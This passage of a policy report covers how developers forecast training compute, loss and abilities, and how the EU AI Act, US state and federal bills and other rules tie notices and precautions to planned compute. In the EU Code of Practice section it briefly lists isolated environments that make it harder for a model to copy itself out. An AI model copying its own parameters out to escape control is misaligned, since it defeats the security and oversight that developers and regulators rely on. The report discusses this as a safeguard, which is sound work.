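The best-known test of a loss forecast is OpenAI's for GPT-4. According to its 2023 technical report, OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The forecast closely matched GPT-4's final loss on a set of internal computer code. OpenAI didn't publish the compute figures, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation.

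Marin's Delphi models provide a more open test. The description of one model in the series, *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, reports that Marin registered its forecast of the final loss before the largest run, which trained a 25-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens with a budget of 10^23 FLOP. The forecast used 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss.

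That percentage makes the prediction look slightly better than it is, because most of the loss is the constant E, which training can't reduce. In DeepMind's fit, E makes up 87% of Chinchilla's loss. If the proportions are similar for Delphi, an error of 0.2% in the total is about 1.5% of the part that training can reduce, which is still very good. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound in extrapolation, even when the law holds, and they recommend using several kinds of evidence instead of one extended curve.

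### Forecasts of particular abilities

Developers want a low loss only because it helps a model do useful things, so they also want to know whether the model will solve problems or write working programs. Small models often can't do these things at all, and a curve fitted to their near-zero scores has no trend to extrapolate. In Delphi, benchmark scores stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOP, although the probability that the models assign to correct answers is already rising.

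Meta forecast Llama 3.1 405B's test performance in two steps. It first used its pilot runs to predict, from compute, the probability that the model would assign to correct answers. It then used the pilot models and the older Llama 2 models to convert that probability into a test score. On ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low, even though it covered a 3,800-fold increase in compute. However, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* plots the forecast for only this benchmark, and multiple-choice questions are a favourable case for forecasting.

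The record is much worse across many tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. The pattern could also change with details of the test. On a common-sense quiz, scores rose steadily for one research group's models but rose and then fell for another's, and the groups had used different numbers of answer choices. The models were small, and Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might remove some of the irregularity.

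Newer methods reduce the errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple law in training compute, so it can be forecast without predicting loss first. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to make the forecasts. Its average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But the network uses a model's accuracy from earlier in training, so it is more useful for predicting the rest of a run than for planning one.

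van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the near-zero scores directly by making the test easier. One method puts a worked solution in front of the model with some of its words hidden. Another lets a stronger model influence each word of the answer. With enough help, even a small model gets some answers right, and its score rises smoothly as the help increases. The researchers fit one formula to model size and amount of help together, then set the help to zero to predict how a large model will do on the original test.

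One test of this used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the largest Delphi model scores 25.9%. With only models of up to 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, the standard method's prediction was off by 13 points and the hinted method's by less than 3. Even with models of up to 10^22 FLOP, the standard method was off by 12. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

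This is probably the most useful advance for anyone trying to foresee a dangerous ability, but the large models already existed, so these weren't forecasts registered in advance. The main comparison also leaves out cases where every model in a family scored zero. The method needs hints from either a test's worked solutions or a stronger model, and both may be missing for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

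A developer can forecast loss correctly and still misjudge what the model will be able to do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially in ability. Lourie and colleagues cite a study in which models with equal loss did have equal ability, as long as they had the same training data. So a developer that changes its data can't rely on its old conversion from loss to ability. Post-training adds more variation. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), recent studies find large differences in performance among models trained with similar compute, because post-training often brings out latent abilities.

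### Forecasts of gains from reinforcement learning

Until recently, developers had no well-tested scaling law for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one. They trained models on maths problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 similar problems they had held back. The pass rate R follows an S-shaped curve:

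R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that it approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. (A and B are not the constants in the loss formula.)

In the largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results closely followed the forecast. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to 16,000 chip-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02, so smaller differences between ceilings mean little.

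The choice of method affected both the ceiling and the speed. For one early version, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that looked better at small budgets were worse at large ones, as Microsoft found with its data mixtures.

These forecasts reach much less far ahead than forecasts for pre-training do.

| Forecast | Increase in compute from pilot to target | Result |
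| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, loss | At least 10,000 times | Close match |
| Delphi, loss | 300 times | Within 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, ARC Challenge | 3,800 times | Slightly too low |
| Delphi, GSM8K, standard method | 1,000 times | 13 points off |
| Delphi, GSM8K, with hints | 1,000 times | Less than 3 points off |
| Reinforcement learning, pass rate | 2 times | Close match |

The reinforcement-learning forecast also began partway through the run it was predicting. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future work to find a law that covers different model sizes and amounts of pre-training. A developer can therefore use their curve to decide whether to continue reinforcement learning, but can't yet rely on it months earlier to decide how much reinforcement learning to plan. If the pass rate is still climbing, the developer has a good reason to use more compute than it planned.

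### Plans that changed during training

The compute forecast is the only one of the three that can fail because the developer changes its plans. Marin's account of training its 32-billion-parameter model describes several such changes. The run began on four groups of Google's AI chips that the provider could take back at any time. It dropped to three groups after 18,500 steps and moved to a reserved cluster of older chips after about 21,000. By then, an estimate based on the original chips and dates would no longer have applied.

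The loss kept jumping, and by step 80,000 Marin could no longer control it. Marin tried repairing the saved state and switching to a different update method, but both failed. It then added a step to the architecture that keeps the numbers in the attention calculation from growing too large, and continued training from the existing parameters. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the jumps disappeared.

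Marin then trained a final phase of 1.07 trillion tokens and had to discard it. Test questions from GSM8K had gotten into the data, and poor shuffling had grouped similar texts. The project went back to step 160,000 and repeated the phase with cleaner data, which raised the GSM8K score from 55% to 69%.

The training that produced the finished model used 6.4 trillion tokens, or about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The discarded phase and the failed repairs add about 17%, and the EU guidelines would probably let a developer leave out most of that.

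Marin intended to make changes as it went, so its run is an extreme case. Microsoft AI completed its 30-trillion-token run without changing the training configuration, although the loss jumped several times early on. It had already trained a 23-billion-parameter model on the same number of tokens. A developer repeating a familiar recipe at a somewhat larger scale can probably forecast its pre-training compute to within a few per cent. One trying a new design should allow for a larger error.

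## Laws that require a report before or during training

By the time a large training run starts, its developer has estimated how much compute it will use. Among the main frontier AI laws in force in December 2026, only the EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify a regulator based on that estimate.

California's law also takes planned compute into account, but uses it to decide which developers the law covers. A developer is covered from the day it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26 FLOP. It then has to publish certain documents and report serious incidents, but it never has to tell the state that the run is happening, so the state mostly learns about models that already exist.

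### Notifying the European Commission

Article 51 of the AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 requires the provider, the company that puts the model on the market, to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will.

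The duty can therefore arise before training. Recital 112 explains that training takes a lot of planning, including "the upfront allocation of compute resources", so providers can know before a run ends whether it will cross the threshold. The European Commission goes further in its guidelines and expects companies to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run starts, since they plan and allocate compute before then.

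If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider sends nothing but keeps monitoring its compute. It has to notify the Commission if it later learns the total will cross the threshold. A provider doesn't have to notify the Commission for reaching the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

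The hypothetical 600-billion-parameter project would report 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. Suppose its pre-training lasts 60 days, at 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The synthetic data already accounts for 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total passes the 10^25 threshold on the third day. If the developer had to report only after that, the Commission might not hear until day 17.

The rule on estimates makes the notice due earlier, but not necessarily before training starts. A developer that finishes its estimate the evening before training could notify the Commission two weeks later and still meet the outer deadline. By then the project would have used about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the threshold. The Commission could reply that the developer knew much earlier, when it reserved the chips, and that two weeks isn't "without delay". The recital supports that reading, but the guidelines don't set a minimum period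 between the notice and the start of training.

Under the guidelines, a developer may have to notify the Commission during training if it can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. For example, if a developer plans 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and will probably add reinforcement learning at 15% of that amount, the expected total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer should notify the Commission even if it hasn't settled the details of the reinforcement learning. If it has no such plan and decides to add reinforcement learning months later, the two weeks run from when it learns that the extra training will take the model over the threshold.

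### Using a forecast to contest the classification

A provider can argue, in the same notification, that its model doesn't pose systemic risks despite its compute. It would usually argue that the model won't match the most advanced models. No test results exist before training, so the Commission accepts forecast benchmark scores, for example from scaling laws fitted to smaller models. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capabilities, including the architecture, the number of parameters and training examples, the training methods, and the tools the model will use.

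The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. It treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, which helps developers just over the threshold. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP uses about a fortieth of Epoch AI's compute estimate for Grok 4, so its developer could plausibly argue that the model will be well behind the leaders. The developer of the invented project, at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, would find that harder to argue.

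The Commission won't exempt a model because of safeguards, whether the provider has already built them or only plans to. It reasons that the model still poses the risk, and that reducing the risk is one of the duties that come with the classification.

The forecasts are a weak point, because it is often hard to tell from small models what larger ones will be able to do. A developer could in good faith extend a flat line from its pilot runs and predict a weak model, then end up with a strong one. It also has an incentive to choose the method that gives the lowest forecast. The Commission would have good reason to ask for the pilot results and for a forecast that uses hints, the method that did much better than the standard one on the Delphi models.

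Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the provider's duties. The guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision, so a two-month training run could end before the Commission decides. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission has to send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end on the day it informs the provider.

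Even after acceptance, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, which could happen if it extends the run or adds a large stage of reinforcement learning. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, even below 10^25 FLOP. The provider then has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and needs new reasons.

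### Which runs the EU covers, and enforcement

The AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put a general-purpose model on the EU market. Its definition of such models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer that plans to sell access in Europe still can't avoid the early estimate by calling the training run research, because under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins at the start of pre-training. But a company that trains a model only for its own use outside the EU could argue that it isn't a provider. This is a serious gap if developers keep their strongest models for internal use, as Anthropic was doing in late 2026.

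The notification duty has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative and fine the company, but only if it learns of the training run.

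### The American rule on planned runs

The United States briefly had a similar rule. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, powerful "dual-use" models, which have both civilian and military uses. Until the department set its own definition, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

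Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, how they protected it from theft and sabotage, who held the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. They also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that peak takes roughly 100,000 chips as fast as the H100, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The government could thus have compared a company's training plans with its hardware.

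In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to make the reporting quarterly. A company would have had to notify the department if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

Quarterly reports would often have given more warning than the EU procedure. If a developer decided in January to start training on July 1, its first-quarter report would have been due on April 15, 11 weeks before the run. But a developer that moved quickly could have started before its next report was due. If it decided in May to start on July 1, its report would have been due on July 15, two weeks after training began.

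President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the Commerce Department never completed the regulation. No federal law has since replaced the duty to report planned runs.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started training, a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations. Without the words "intends to use", a developer could say on the first day of a run, when the total is close to zero, that it hadn't trained a frontier model yet.

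However, intention counts only once training has started. A company with a signed plan for a run of 10^27 FLOP and no earlier frontier model becomes a frontier developer when the run begins.

The developer's duties then depend partly on its revenue. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

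None of these documents is a notice of a training run. A start-up with no revenue becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins its first run of 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't have to send the state anything unless an incident occurs. The summaries of internal use come closest to early warning because they can reveal a model before its release, but a developer can't use a model internally until it has trained it.

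New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations and the same revenue limit of $500 million for large developers. New York is stricter on incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Large developers must also give a new state office a statement that identifies the company and its owners. The statement does not cover when the company plans to train a frontier model or how much compute it will use.

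Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and it was law by October. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise describes an emerging consensus that developers should write and publish safety frameworks, but that consensus doesn't include notice of planned training runs.

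California may go further. In November 2026 it announced proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). A monitor inside a company could learn of a planned training run even without a separate rule requiring the company to report it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. It grew out of their draft of a broader AI law, which, according to Roll Call, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. As introduced, the bill sets its threshold at more than 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward it.

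The bill covers developers in three groups by size, measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies.

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model by its release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, register, hire a compliance auditor each year and report risks from internal use every three months |
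| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed independent organisation to assess its safety practices |

As in California, a company becomes a frontier developer by training a frontier model or starting to train one. But the July text leaves out California's phrase "intends to use" and defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. Read literally, this definition excludes a model halfway through its run. If compute is counted as in California, the invented project's model would meet the definition only late in its reinforcement learning. That reading would give the words about starting training almost no effect, so a court would probably look at the planned total. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by copying California's phrase.

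Under the registration rule, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contact details. The developer renews it once a year, or sooner if those details change or a model gets a new owner. It can start any number of training runs between filings, so the rule does not give the department advance notice of each run.

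A new developer could finish its first pre-training run before registering, because it has 90 days to register after it first qualifies as large. If a registered developer let its statement lapse for a 60-day run, the specific penalty of $10,000 a day would total $600,000, which is less than 1% of the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at rental prices. The bill's general penalty of up to $1 million a day might also apply, and would be a stronger deterrent.

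The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. This power could in principle stop a training run, but the Secretary would need a written factual basis, and the bill doesn't require anyone to report the run beforehand.

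Independent assessors could partly make up for this, but only very large developers would have them. The assessors would have access to a company's records and staff, report at least every six months, and refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. They would probably hear about large training runs, but would have to report one only if it affected their assessment.

Trahan released a revised version in November 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that it sets a federal minimum for AI laws and adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems train more capable successors. A later article, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), describes the revised version as the least prescriptive of the three main federal proposals, with no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte hadn't formally joined it by December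 4.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Democratic Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues write that the bill would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations carrying out the assessments. This would give strong control over what reaches the public, but approval would come after the developer had trained the model and could already be using it.

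Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made a similar proposal earlier, in 2025, that would require the Department of Energy to test models before they could go on the market. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the rule would cover any developer whose systems crossed a set compute threshold.

The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19, 2026, and a discussion draft soon after. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. It doesn't mention a compute threshold.

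Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations instead of government staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on another proposal, argues that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors. It also warns that weak staffing at the agency would weaken such a system.

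The SAFE draft's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of those inputs to quantify. CAISI could, for example, limit a company's next model to three times the training compute of its last one.

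A limit like that would require most of what a notification rule requires. The company would have to forecast the run before starting, CAISI would have to see the forecast, and both would have to agree on what counts toward the limit. Suppose the developer of the invented project had used 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP for its previous model. The limit would be three times that, or 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP. The new project would be within the limit under California's counting method (1.035 × 10^26) but over it under the EU's (1.095 × 10^26).

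Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three proposals and think its biggest problem is delay. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If the training compute of frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will increase about elevenfold in that time.

None of the three proposals had become law by early December 2026. None would override stronger state laws, so if Congress passed one, developers would still have to follow California's rules where those are stricter.

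### What the White House requires

The Trump administration relies mainly on reviews of finished models. Roll Call reported that shortly before June 4, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton.

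That body has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. This suggests that developers already seek approval before major releases, whatever the June order calls the reviews. As reported, neither the reviews nor the auditor deadline depends on planned compute or requires notice of a training run. An auditor with good access might see a company's training plans, but would be working for the company.

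### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Its enforcement decree makes cumulative training compute of 10^26 FLOP one of the conditions for extra safety duties. A company that meets the conditions must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The duty depends on compute the developer has already used, so it doesn't require a report on a planned run. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

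China's main rules on generative AI don't depend on training compute. Under interim measures from 2023, a company has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The measures don't apply to a model that a company develops without offering it to the public, so a developer could train a very large model without triggering them until it prepared to launch a service.

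### The rules compared

| Rule | What triggers it | Does it require notice of a planned run? | Main report and deadline | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Actual or expected compute above 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Compute estimate and method, within two weeks of knowing | In force; fines possible since August 2, 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | Training, or intent to train, above 10^26 (10^23 for biological data) | Yes | Plans, security and test results, on an ongoing basis | Revoked in January 2025 |
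| US Commerce Department proposal | A run above 10^26, under way or planned within six months | Yes | Quarterly notice, then answers within 30 days | Never completed |
| California SB 53 | Starting a run intended to exceed 10^26, or having trained a frontier model | No | Critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier development above 10^26 | No | Incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
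| FRONTIER Act, July text | Starting or completing training of a model above 10^26 | No | Critical incidents within 72 hours; registration for large developers | Bill, revised in November |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Approval applies at release | Approval before release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Possibly, through limits on inputs | Government testing before deployment | Discussion draft |
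| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Compute already used of at least 10^26, with other conditions | No | Results of risk management, to the ministry | In force; fines on hold |
| China's interim measures | Offering a public service that could influence opinion | No | Security assessment and registration | In force |

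## Precautions that scale with planned compute

Notifying a regulator of a planned training run doesn't make the run any safer. Making it safer takes precautions, such as stronger security or a test partway through, and a rule can tie these to training compute in four ways. It can use compute to determine whether a precaution is required, how strict it is, or when during the run the developer has to act, or it can cap the compute used in the run.

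The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, would have imposed a set of safety duties only on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

The EU AI Act sets stricter requirements for models trained with more compute. Providers have to document general-purpose models, and the Commission usually takes 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Above 10^25 FLOP, providers normally also have to assess systemic risks and protect the model from theft.

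Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called for a full set of tests when a model had improved as much as it would from a fourfold increase in compute. If a model tested just below a danger threshold, the officer in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase in compute until stronger safeguards were ready.

Precautions that must be in place before training depend on the compute forecast. During a run, the developer can time tests by the compute used so far, which it can read from its own records.

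### What has to be ready before training starts

Security is needed throughout training, whereas some precautions, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, can wait until the model has users. The developer saves checkpoints during the run, and each one contains a complete working copy of the model. The invented 600-billion-parameter model takes up 1.2 terabytes in a 16-bit format. A thief inside the network could copy it in 16 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, copying it would take 111 days.

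The earliest checkpoints aren't worth stealing, because anyone can download better models. The hypothetical run performs 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes the compute of Llama 3.1 405B on day 26. Its checkpoints become more capable than any model available for free sometime before or after that day, depending on the developer's methods. The developer can't know the date in advance, so it needs the security from the start.

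Starting the run and pausing it later to fix the security would also be expensive. The run needs about 43,000 chips as fast as the H100, which together cost $1.6–3.1 million a day to rent, so a month's pause would cost about half as much as all of pre-training.

A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, gives the usual scale for this kind of security. ("Weights" is another word for parameters.)

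| Security level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by those agencies |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, judged that no AI company had reached SL3. Anthropic's 2025 policy described a security standard, ASL-3, meant to defend against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. The company expected the standard to occupy 5–10% of its employees. It didn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process the model's parameters. The policy allowed Anthropic to continue training a dangerous model if it met the security standard, even if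 the safeguards against misuse by customers weren't ready.

Developers also need a shutdown procedure when training starts, because they may have to stop the training job. SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model and every modified version under the developer's control. Developers can't shut down a stolen copy, which is another reason to put security first.

A written risk assessment can affect the decision to train a model only if it is done before training. At that point it must rely on forecasts rather than test results for the new model, and forecasts of particular abilities are often poor. But the developer can still write down which test results would make it pause, before spending $94–188 million on pre-training gives it a strong reason to interpret those results favourably.

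Tests need preparation too, because the developer has to write them, choose which checkpoints to test and set aside chips. If it misses a test point, it can test the saved checkpoint later, but by then it will also have newer checkpoints that are probably more capable. Staff may start using the model as soon as training ends, or even earlier, so tests scheduled for the weeks before public release can come too late to protect against internal misuse.

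### What SB 1047 would have required

Before the initial training of a covered model, the bill would have required a developer to:

- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by well-resourced attackers such as state hacking groups
- be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly
- adopt a written safety and security protocol, with a testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown
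- make senior staff responsible for following it
- publish the protocol, with redactions, and send a copy to the state's Attorney General

Receiving the protocol would have given California some warning of a company's first large run, which the state's current law doesn't provide. But the protocol didn't have to include the run's start date or planned compute.

Before releasing the model or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, it couldn't use or release the model.

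The invented run passes 10^26 only with reinforcement learning, and the bill didn't make clear whether this later training counted towards the initial 10^26. If it did, a developer that decided on reinforcement learning only after pre-training could still secure the model before the next stage, but it would already have missed the bill's deadline, which was "before beginning to initially train" the model.

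The cost condition could also have exempted the run. With reinforcement learning, the run takes about 72 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost $108–216 million at $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour. Below about $1.39 per hour, the cost falls under $100 million. Cheaper chips would therefore have raised the compute threshold in practice. At $1 per hour, a developer could have performed 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before reaching $100 million. From 2027, a state agency was to update the compute thresholds every year, but the dollar amount would have changed only with inflation.

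The maximum fine for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety also depended on compute. It was 10% of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For the invented run, the first fine could have reached $11–22 million.

If a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the cloud provider also had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to shut down the chips it rented. A developer that rented its hardware would have faced this check even if it ignored the rest of the law.

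In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

### Export controls on model parameters

The US government briefly tied security to a compute threshold through export law. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly restricted exports of AI chips. It also required a licence to export the parameters of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the parameters were already public. Companies from the United States and close allies could export to many destinations without a licence if they met security conditions for storing the parameters.

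A developer planning a run above the threshold in a foreign data centre would have had good reason to check the site's security before starting. But in May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework.

### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act states the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, gives companies a more detailed way to comply.

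A company that signs the Code must write a framework explaining how it will assess and reduce risks. The framework defines levels of risk by what models can do, and the company can strengthen its security in stages as the model's capabilities grow. Once a model's compute brings it under these rules, their strictness therefore depends mostly on its capabilities.

Compute can still determine when companies test a model. Companies agree to run "lighter-touch" tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points throughout development. They may define these points by training compute, time, stage of development, the number of people with access or other criteria, but they have to justify their choice.

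Suppose the invented developer tests its model at each doubling of pre-training compute, with the last test at the end of the run. Its final three tests fall on days 15, 30 and 60, so half of all pre-training happens between the last two. If it instead tested every 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, it would run a test every ten days. Testing at doublings makes more sense if each doubling brings a similar improvement. Scaling laws suggest this for the loss, but dangerous abilities can appear less regularly.

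Security has to cover at least insiders and outside attackers other than states, and companies have to take account of the capabilities they expect as well as those they have measured. The listed measures include:

- a register of every device that stores the parameters
- strong encryption
- limits on how fast data can leave systems with access to the parameters
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out
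- checks for tampering with the training data

The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose parameters are publicly available. Read literally, this exemption could cover the early checkpoints of the hypothetical run, so the security duty would begin partway through training. A company would be unwise to rely on that, because an attacker who gets into the network in the first week may still be there in the fifth.

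The framework can also be due after training has passed the EU's threshold. Companies have to confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. If a new signatory notifies the Commission on the first day of the invented run, the framework is due on day 28. By then, pre-training alone has used 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than four times the threshold. A company that already sells such models should have a framework in place.

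### The invented run from planning to release

The table shows how the EU Code would apply to the 600-billion-parameter project, and how SB 1047 would have applied if it had become law. The assumptions are that the developer plans the reinforcement learning from the start, that this training counts towards SB 1047's threshold, and that the developer notifies the Commission on day 1.

| Stage | EU Code of Practice | SB 1047 |
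| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Prepare the framework and security | Put security, shutdown capability and written protocol in place; send the protocol to the Attorney General |
| Day 1 | Protect the model in line with its current and expected capabilities | Start training only if all of these are ready |
| Day 28 | Confirm the framework, if the company is new to the Code | No new duty |
| Days 15, 30 and 60 | Run lighter tests at the chosen trigger points | Follow the testing procedure in the protocol |
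| First internal use | Go ahead only if the risks are acceptable | Assess critical harm, record the tests and add safeguards; file a compliance statement within 30 days |
| Release | Complete a full risk assessment beforehand and normally give the Commission a report by the release date | Complete the same assessment as for internal use, if not already done |
| After release | Update the report, at least every six months for the company's most capable models if they keep changing | Hire an outside auditor every year; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

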